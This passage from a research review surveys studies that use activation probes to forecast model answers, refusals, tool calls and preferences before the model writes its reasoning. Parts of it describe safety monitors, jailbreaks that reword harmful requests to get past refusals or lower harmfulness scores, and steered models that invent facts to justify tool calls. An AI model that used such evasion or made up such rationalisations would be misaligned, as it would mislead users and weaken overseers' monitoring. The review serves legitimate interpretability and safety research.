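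Their clearest case is parity, in which the model must say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Both models counted through the sequence in writing. With one digit left to count, the probe scored 0.51 for both, where guessing scores 0.5. After the last digit, it scored 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

Parity is a demanding test because a partial count gives no hint of the final answer, as one more occurrence turns odd into even. But the whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model that could count it internally would have the answer before writing. These models could not, since they scored close to chance when they had to answer without reasoning. Even with one digit left, the probe showed no sign that the models had taken the last simple step in advance.

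On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, accuracy rose sharply at the first few tokens. But on almost every task, the early probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden calculation. Alternatively, the model may not compute its best direct answer until it has to give one, which may also have happened when Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning.

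Xu and colleagues also question whether being able to predict the length of a model's reasoning from its activations is a sign of planning, as Dong and colleagues had taken it to be. On parity, the first activations predicted the length well, but longer sequences take longer to count. In another task, the model had to determine whether two points in a network were connected. The length of its reasoning then depended on the path between them, which is hard to see from the prompt, and the prediction was poor.

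In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tracked the intermediate steps of arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The model learns from three examples to write out the steps, so it first states the sub-answer, B=5, and then the final answer, A=6. For every token and layer, the researchers trained one linear probe for each value on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no calculation with the training set.

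In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain of thought identified B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the chain, probes identified both with at least 97% accuracy. In eight other models, accuracy for A before the chain ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. Five of those models scored exactly 17.8%, so their probes were probably choosing the most common digit. Accuracy for B ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%, which suggests that some models have partial information about the first step before they write it.

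The researchers then replaced activations with those from another problem. Replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. They concluded that the reasoning is a faithful record of how the model reaches its answer.

This patching test is less decisive than it appears because the models had learned to copy the equations into their reasoning before solving them, and the experiment left that copy in place. A model could therefore recalculate from the copy after the activations in the question were changed. The test shows that the final answer depends on the written steps, but it could miss information the model already had before writing them. Kudo and colleagues say they did not study whether activations in the question determine the reasoning itself. Shalev Merin (2026), who reports a retest in *Copied,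 Mixed or Computed?*, agrees with them about the sub-answer but leaves open the possibility of a weak early signal for the final answer.

### Can the model solve the task without writing?

Across these results, whether a model settles its answer before writing seems to depend mostly on how much of the task it can solve without written steps. Kudo and colleagues explain their disagreement with Cox and colleagues by noting that a model can judge a sentence about sports from what it already knows, whereas their own arithmetic problems require one result before the next. They also point out that Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction, the task most like these arithmetic problems.

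A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in later steps. This is a reason to expect that answers requiring many dependent steps are not settled before the chain of thought. A probe can predict an answer the model has not computed only if the probe computes the answer itself or the question contains a shortcut.

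Xu and colleagues put this condition to practical use. They let a model write five tokens of reasoning and read the probabilities $p_i$ that their probe gave to the $C = 20$ possible answers. They then calculated

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 when the probe puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it considers all answers equally likely. If $\bar{H}$ fell below 0.1, the model skipped its reasoning and answered at once. Qwen3-32B did this on 16.2% of common-sense questions and 12.4% of general-knowledge questions, but on only 1.2% of GPQA questions and never on parity. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 points. The method saved little overall, since the model skipped its reasoning on only 2.8% of questions across all the tasks. But it did tend to pick out questions for which the reasoning was unnecessary.

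Whether an answer is settled before the chain of thought depends on the model as well as the task. Boppana and colleagues gave the same MMLU questions to DeepSeek-R1 and to smaller models trained on its outputs. Early in the reasoning, probes on DeepSeek-R1 were accurate, while those on the 1.5-billion-parameter model were near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A larger model knows more, so it can answer more questions without working through them. As models improve, answers that now emerge during the reasoning may become readable before it starts.

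Gemma 2 9B's results on logical deduction only partly fit this account. The model was right 65.4% of the time without reasoning and 89.6% with it, which suggests it needed to write out its reasoning. Yet a probe at the colon predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.878. The direct-answer prompt may have understated the model's ability, because the examples in that prompt also contained no reasoning. When the examples kept their reasoning and only the model's own reasoning was left out, it changed only 20% of its correct answers.

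An early answer is also not always final. The model that changed its answer about Python had high internal confidence in the wrong option, and false reasoning reversed most of the predictable answers about anachronisms. A probe can identify the answer a model will probably give unless its reasoning changes that answer. This suggests that decisions that need little calculation, such as whether to call a tool, should often be readable early, but written reasoning could still reverse them.

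## Can refusal or compliance be forecast before the model responds?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Deciding whether to refuse usually takes little computation, so a probe may be able to forecast the decision from the model's activations on the prompt alone. An operator could use such forecasts to stop harmful replies and to prevent refusals of harmless requests.

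Refusal is easy to confuse with harmfulness, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones. A probe that detects only whether a request is harmful, but does so perfectly, will predict the response correctly in 194 of 200 cases, or 97%. It will be wrong in the other six, the only cases where someone who already knew whether the request was harmful would learn anything from a forecast. A study tests whether refusal can be forecast only if its labels record what the model did.

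### The refusal direction

The best-known work on refusal used the type of prompt as its label. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations,

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The researchers read the activations at the tokens that a chat template adds between the user's request and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate for $r$. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

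"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing one direction in each model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refused, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B with the direction added replied that yoga could be dangerous. Something along this direction therefore causally affects whether the models refuse.

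But these experiments did not measure how well $r$ predicts whether a model will refuse. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. The steering results don't settle which, because if a model refuses whatever it represents as harmful, adding a representation of harmfulness will also produce refusals.

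Later work has also complicated the idea that refusal has a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request was unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), activations for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge were less alike at every layer than those for matched control prompts. A probe trained on one kind of refusal might therefore miss another, even if the same steering vector can produce both.

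### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, counting a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

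One study compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template's closing tokens. Either position could carry information about the entire request, because the model has read all of it by then. Zhao and colleagues had found signs that the models form much of the refusal only while processing the closing tokens.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for the two ordinary groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then scored any other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

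$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

This score can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal for an ordinary request, because the two reference groups differ in both. Only the exceptions can separate the two, so the table shows which group those requests resembled on average.

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the prompt |
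|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations varied with the type of request at the first position and with the model's response at the second. The pattern at the last token of the prompt appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. These results are averages over groups of requests, so they do not show how accurately the response to a single request can be forecast.

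Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. Adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

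Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", as expected if the model now represented the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

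This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues think this direction mainly encodes surface signals of refusal, and "No" is such a signal. Adding the direction could push the model towards "No" strongly enough to hide any change in its assessment. The reverse test, on harmful requests, has the same weakness, because the model normally answered "Certainly" and subtracting the refusal direction pushed it towards that same answer.

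To see how often the two representations diverge, the researchers turned the harmfulness score into a detector and applied it to the exceptions. The detector classified the type of request, so it did not forecast the response.

| Exceptions that the detector classified correctly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

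When these models refused a harmless request, they usually still represented it as harmless. Llama 2 also represented as harmful nearly all the harmful requests it accepted, but the other two models did so for only a little over half of theirs. They may have accepted some of the others because they did not detect the harm. The lower figures may also be partly due to the cut-off, which Zhao and colleagues set at zero, noting that the best value could be different.

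### Borderline requests

Many harmless requests that models refuse contain alarming words. One of the paper's examples is a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A probe at the end of such a request may correctly classify it as harmless, which would wrongly suggest that the model will answer. Activations at the end of the prompt are better for forecasting the response than those at the end of the request.

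An operator could learn more by reading both positions. A high harmfulness score with a low refusal score suggests that the model is about to comply with a request it represents as harmful, which is the most important case for a safety monitor to catch. The opposite combination suggests a needless refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found the first combination in some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Other jailbreaks, which reworded the request persuasively, sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. The detector caught between 42% and 75% of the successful persuasive jailbreaks, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught at most 18%.

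The harmfulness score also hardly changed when the researchers trained a model further to accept harmful requests. They consider this an advantage, since the detector would still flag those requests. But they report similar results for the representation of refusal. If that also stayed much the same while the model stopped refusing, a forecast based on it would have been wrong, so a probe for refusal may need retraining whenever the model changes.

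Borderline requests are also the hardest to forecast when researchers ask a model directly what it will do. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil had four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predict whether they would refuse a request, then compared each prediction with the model's actual response in a fresh conversation. The predictions separated refusal from compliance well overall, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 2.4 to 3.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99 under the usual assumptions. Sensitivity fell substantially for requests near the boundary of what the models would accept. The study used written predictions rather than readings of activations, but it shows that an average over easy and hard requests can obscure much weaker performance on the hard ones.

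### Forecasting the response from the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained a linear probe to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer or refuse a prompt. The probe's input was the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 18 of 32, and its training labels came from the model's actual responses.

The tests used three datasets. KnownUnknown and SelfAware mix answerable and unanswerable questions. On these, the model had to reason aloud before answering or declining, so the forecast had to be correct about a decision several sentences away. WildJailbreak mixes malicious and harmless requests, and the prompt instructed the model to refuse the malicious ones.

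The probe made a forecast only when it was confident. If $p$ is the probability it gives to its preferred outcome, Ashok and May looked for the lowest threshold $q$ that satisfied

$$\frac{\text{number of correct forecasts with } p \ge q}{\text{number of forecasts with } p \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

on a set of cases held back for this purpose. Below the threshold, the system made no forecast and let the model respond as usual.

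On the test cases, the probe made confident forecasts for 83% of WildJailbreak requests, 44% of SelfAware questions and just over 15% of KnownUnknown questions. More than 90% of these forecasts were correct. An operator would therefore get about 830 forecasts for 1,000 requests like those in WildJailbreak, fewer than 83 of them wrong, but only about 150 for 1,000 questions like those in KnownUnknown.

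Ashok and May describe the error rate as provably bounded, based on theory that assumes new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Their rule also chooses the threshold from measured accuracy, so 90% accuracy is a target rather than a guaranteed minimum. When they used the same method to predict whether a reply would follow a required data format, accuracy fell as low as 84%.

The WildJailbreak result is the most impressive of the three but the hardest to interpret. The model had explicit instructions to refuse malicious requests, and many requests in the dataset are plainly malicious or plainly harmless. A probe that detected only malice would therefore score well, even though the labels came from the model's actual responses. The first version of the paper does not compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text of the request. The accuracy figure also combines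 forecasts of refusal and compliance, so it does not show how many refusals the probe correctly forecast.

According to the abstract of the later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, a warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. The system would be less useful if it also stopped many harmless requests.

Some evidence suggests that activations add to what the words of a prompt reveal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would decline a question or make up an answer, with the model's own response as the label. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than a classifier based on word frequencies. All the refusals came from questions about events after the model's training data ended, and among those questions the advantage was 9.6 points. A probe for whether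 the answer would be correct beat the best text baseline by at most about 3 points, a difference within the noise.

This difference makes sense, because the model itself produces the refusal, while the correctness of an answer also depends on facts outside the model. But word frequencies are a crude summary of a question, so a better text-based predictor might close part of the gap. Probes that pick up only information about the question are also a problem when predicting many other decisions.

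### Forecasting refusal in reasoning models

Ordinary chat models often begin a refusal with words such as "I'm sorry", so a probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt may be predicting little more than the next token. Reasoning models are a harder test because they can write many sentences before it becomes clear whether they will comply.

Their first words also reveal very little about whether they will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) sorted responses to harmful requests by whether the model eventually refused or produced harmful instructions, and used the logit lens to see which opening tokens each layer favoured. In both groups, the last layers favoured words such as "Okay" and "Alright" and suppressed words that typically begin a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in a small reasoning model depended on both the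 written reasoning and the activations.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict the outcome from that reasoning. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all of them reasoning models. Every request was harmful, and the label was whether an automated judge rated the model's final response as safe. This avoids the main problem with prompt types, because a probe that detected only whether a request was harmful would not help predict the label.

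The researchers trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the reasoning and compared it with monitors that read the text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for predicting safe responses by s1.1-7B, one of the smaller models, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the known rate of safe responses | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
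| Text classifier trained on the same task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Classifier for harmful content in the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Text monitors performed poorly because harmful content in the reasoning did not reliably lead to a harmful response. In one case, s1.1 identified a task as illegal in its reasoning but still gave harmful instructions, and the reverse also happened. Seven computer science graduate students and the larger GPT-4.1 all did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. Students who had seen 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

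The probe's advantage was smaller in some other tests. On StrongReject, it led the best text monitor by 17 points for the 7B model but by 8 to 9 points for the 14B and 32B versions. For two other models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had the best F1 score, but a text classifier matched or beat it on a measure based on the whole ranking of cases instead of a single cut-off. The text monitors date from 2025, and newer language models may be better at monitoring such reasoning.

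Chan and colleagues then applied the probe before the reasoning was complete. On StrongReject, its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The early score is well above guessing, so the activations already contained information that helped predict the response once the model had processed the request. The model may already have been leaning towards refusal or compliance, or the probe may have learned which kinds of harmful request this model tends to comply with.

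Probes predicted distant responses much better when they were given more of the reasoning. After 30 to 40 sentences, they predicted a response that was still 50 sentences away with an F1 score of 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the score at that distance was 35 to 40. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to be reliable.

Surprisingly, probes trained only on complete reasoning forecast the response better than probes trained to predict ahead. A probe trained on complete reasoning in effect estimates how the model would respond if it stopped reasoning now, so it forecasts well when further reasoning rarely changes the outcome. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that models often decide early whether to comply. However, they did not alter the activations, and they acknowledge that the relationship between activations and response may be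 only a correlation.

Their models had also learned to reason from mathematical and scientific problems, with no further safety training. Up to three quarters of the responses in their data were unsafe. Commercial reasoning models usually receive safety training, which might make a model's reasoning a better guide to its response. A probe would then have less to add. Safety training would also make compliance rarer, and so harder to forecast without many false alarms.

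## Can a tool call be read before the model deliberates?

A tool call is short, structured text that a language model writes to have other software do something, such as look up the weather or issue a refund. The program running the model recognises the call, executes it and adds the result to the text. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task through a series of tool calls.

Tool calls make a useful test because a model either calls a tool or doesn't, so researchers can label its decision without judging the wording of a reply. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before the call, often several hundred tokens of it, so a forecast made at the end of the prompt has to predict what the model will do after all that text. If models decide early when little calculation is needed, as the results on answers suggest, researchers should be able to read many tool calls from the activations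 at the end of the prompt.

### Forecasts before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Its two benchmarks each pair a user's request with a list of available tools. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no available tool can help. A call is right in about 57% of cases. The other combines two parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that a tool can meet and one with requests for which none of the listed tools is relevant.

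The researchers let each model reason and respond, then labelled each case by whether the model called a tool. They trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each sampled layer at each of nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth. AUROC dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 again by the end. Forecasts made before the reasoning agreed with those made at the end in more than 80% of cases. Two independent forecasts that each predicted a call 57% of the time would agree in 51%. In the remaining cases, fewer than 20%, either the reasoning changed the decision or the early probe was wrong.

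Esakkiraja and colleagues think the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It could also come from where the probes read, since the position before the reasoning always follows the same template text, while the position 5% of the way through falls on a different word each time. A probe there may also pick up whatever the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that probes placed just before a model named a candidate answer recovered that candidate far more accurately than the final answer, although the final answer was easier to recover in a test with a different model and task. Models often name a tool before rejecting it, so a reading taken midway through the reasoning may reflect a tool the model later rejects.

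### Steering towards or away from a call

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal affects the decision by steering the models' activations. They took the difference between the average activations before calls and before no-call responses, then steered along it in one direction to induce calls and in the other to suppress them. The table shows how many decisions changed at the greatest steering strength. Each figure is based on 100 test cases.

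| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered the model with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, and none of its decisions changed. The flips are therefore unlikely to result from general disruption.

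In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not volume, then wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

Such rationalisation was typical of induced calls. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the changes in behaviour into six categories. In 156 of the 161 induced calls whose category they agreed on, the steered model either made up facts or user intentions, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering suppressed a call, the model more often hesitated. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked for more information.

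These examples show that a model can write reasoning to fit a decision researchers have forced on it. They are weaker evidence about its ordinary reasoning. If no tool fits the request, no good argument exists for calling one, so a model pushed into a call can hardly justify it without a false or weak step.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the early signal. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout the text that followed. The vector could have acted on the reasoning or directly on the final choice. The steering experiments of Cox and colleagues have the same weakness.

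Two details in the results suggest that much of the effect did come later. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the same steering induced calls in only 29% of When2Call cases, compared with 62% when it reasoned. If the state before the reasoning fixed the decision, these rates should be similar. The decisions that flipped were also ones the model had reasoned about for longer, on average, without steering. This held for both models, both benchmarks and both directions, although in one comparison the difference was tiny. Steering may have worked mainly on decisions that were still open.

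### Is the decision already in the prompt?

Anyone who reads the "Baby Shark" prompt can predict that a competent model won't call the volume tool. Most BFCL cases are just as predictable, because half include a suitable tool and half don't. A probe that detected only whether a listed tool matched the request would therefore predict the model's decision well, even if the model had not yet made one. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not compare their probes with a classifier that reads only the prompt, so their probes may be detecting only this match.

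*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared a probe with a text-only baseline on a related decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664 and the baseline with 0.631, a difference within the margins of error. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but it may only have been detecting the conclusion the model had already written.

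They also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's choices with an AUROC of 0.997, while a text baseline scored 0.621. This is close to reading the output, since the decision was the next thing the model wrote. But it shows that activations can reveal a decision that the text baseline predicts poorly, which is the pattern one would want to see in the tool-call experiments.

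Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B could hardly do this task, speaking at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Deciding whether any listed tool fits a request is probably much easier, which may be why tool calls were readable early and choices about whether to speak were not. The conversations were synthetic and the full probe analysis covers one model, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

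### Needing a tool and calling one

Some probes predict whether a model needs a tool rather than whether it will call one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six models attempt tasks without tools and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. But the models called tools far more often than they needed to. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models could solve without tools.

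Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared when four models needed a tool with when they called it. They counted a tool as necessary if a model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. Depending on the model, it either called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

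In the arithmetic tests, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator in 2,085 of 4,000 problems but called it in only 1,126, many of which it could solve alone. Forecasting a call exactly when the model needed the calculator would therefore be right only 46% of the time, compared with 72% for always forecasting "no call".

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe for whether the model needs a tool and another for whether it calls one. Both often worked, but the action probe worked across more layers and positions. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. They take this to explain why models fail to act on what they represent about their own limits. The angle alone is weak evidence, since *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that two probes for the same distinction can also be nearly perpendicular.

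Information about whether the model needs a tool is still useful to an operator. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked calls according to the need probe, the mismatch for Qwen3-8B on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. This improves the model's behaviour without requiring a forecast of what the model would have done by itself.

### Which tool will the model call?

When several tools are available, a forecast also has to name the right one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied this choice in 12 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each tool $t$, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests, which gives a tool vector $\bar{h}_t$. They classified a new request by the tool vector closest to its activation. To switch the model from tool $a$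 to tool $b$, they changed the activation $h$ at that single token to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a).$$

In the main experiment, with 15 tools, steering switched the call in 56% to 78% of tool pairs across the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters. Without steering, those models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs. In the three models examined most closely, random vectors of equal length switched at most three of 210 pairs.

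An earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported that steering switched the model's choice of tool 77% to 100% of the time. The revised version counts a switch only if the model writes the target tool's full name. This matters because steering at the last layer changes only the first token, so it could not switch a call from "get_weather" to "get_news", which both begin with "get". On a list of real programming interfaces, the steered model usually chose a tool from the right subject area, but it chose the right tool in only about a third of pairs or fewer.

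The edit applies to one token, so it isolates a position better than the steering of Esakkiraja and colleagues. But that token comes just before the tool's name, because the prompt in these experiments already contained the opening of the call. Steering there could only be raising the name's score. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the steering vector that pointed towards the tool names in the model's output. Almost no switches remained at the last layer, but 92% to 100% remained at the best middle layers. Part of the choice therefore forms before the last layer, though at a token that comes after any deliberation would have ended.

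Activation readings predicted the correct tool less accurately than a small text encoder that saw only the request. On BFCL, the encoder was right in 81% of cases, while readings from three instruction-tuned models were right in 53% to 74%. The models themselves wrote the correct tool in at least 90%. These figures use the benchmark's correct answers as labels, so they do not measure how well a model's mistakes can be predicted. To predict mistakes, Wu and colleagues used the gap between an activation's similarity to the closest tool vector and its similarity to the next closest. A small gap indicated a likely error, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, but each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

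Another test did predict the model's own next call. In simulated conversations with airline customers, probes on the activations just before the tool's name identified the tool in 61% to 89% of cases across five models. Always guessing the most common tool would have been right in at most 57% of cases. Probes trained with one set of meaningless tool names worked about as well when the researchers reassigned the names, so the probes had not just learned to recognise a name. The next call might still have been predictable from the text of the conversation alone, and the test had no text-only baseline to check this.

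### Several actions ahead

A monitor for an agent would be more useful if it could predict more than the next call. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether probes on GPT-OSS-20B could predict whole sequences of actions. Random guessing would get each action right 25% of the time. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, the best probe predicted the next action correctly in 66.5% of cases. Activations from before the reasoning worked best for longer sequences, but the probe got all of the next five actions right in only 7.3% of cases, and all of the next seven in 3.8%.

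These figures are low partly because the measure is strict. A probe that got each action right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would get five in a row right about 8% of the time. The paper suggests that reasoning makes the activations reflect the next step more and the broader course of the task less. If so, the best time to read the activations depends on how far ahead one wants to predict.

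The trace of a plan in an agent's activations may also weaken as the agent proceeds. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) had agents write out a plan for simulated household tasks and measured how strongly this step showed in their activations afterwards. The measure was 4.1 times smaller at the second action after the plan than at the first. This weakening could make later actions harder to read from the same signal, although the plan may still be guiding the agent.

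For longer tasks, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) took readings at 72,912 points, each just before an agent's next action, to predict when the agent needed to compress its record of the task or recall something from it. The researchers kept all readings for the same question together when splitting the data, so a probe could not score well by recognising a question from its training set. But the labels came from another language model's judgement of what the agent needed, which may differ from what the agent did.

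For safety, it may be enough to predict how risky the next action is. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used probes to do this for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, with accuracies of 90.3% and 88.5%. The F1 scores, averaged so that each level of risk counted equally, were 0.64 and 0.62, so the probes must have done much worse on some levels than on others. An operator would need to know whether they missed the most dangerous actions.

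## Can a model's preferences be read well enough to predict its choices?

When a user asks about the weather, the request largely determines which tool a competent model will call. Other choices have no right answer, such as whether to write a story or solve a puzzle, or how much of a sum of money to give away. To forecast these, researchers need to know the model's preferences, meaning its tendencies to choose one option over another. The term does not imply that the model enjoys or wants anything.

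### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which the model preferred. They used 500 outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and usually repeated each question ten times because random sampling can change the answer. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. If outcome A has average utility $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, the probability of choosing it over B is

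$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose A has an average utility of 1.0 and B of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, and the model should choose A with probability $\Phi(0.6)$, or 73%. If both variances were 2, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would fall to 62%.

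Once researchers have fitted these utilities, they can predict choices between pairs they never presented. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. Using only the utilities and no activations, they predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. A probe is therefore most useful for options the model has not compared with anything.

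Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's average utility and variance from a model's activations as it read that outcome alone. The probes predicted choices more accurately in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to choices. Part of this improvement is probably because larger models choose more consistently, since the fitted utilities also predicted their choices better. A utility can be fitted directly only for an outcome the model has already compared with others, so comparing the two methods tests new pairings of familiar outcomes rather than new outcomes.

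### New tasks and new topics

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary chat requests and harmful requests. From these choices, they fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. On tasks absent from the probe's training data, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

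A probe could achieve much of this by recognising topics. If a model always prefers maths to fiction, a probe that detects maths will predict every choice between the two, but it will do no better than chance on choices between two maths problems. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on vectors from a separate text encoder did worse, and the gap was wider on topics left out of training.

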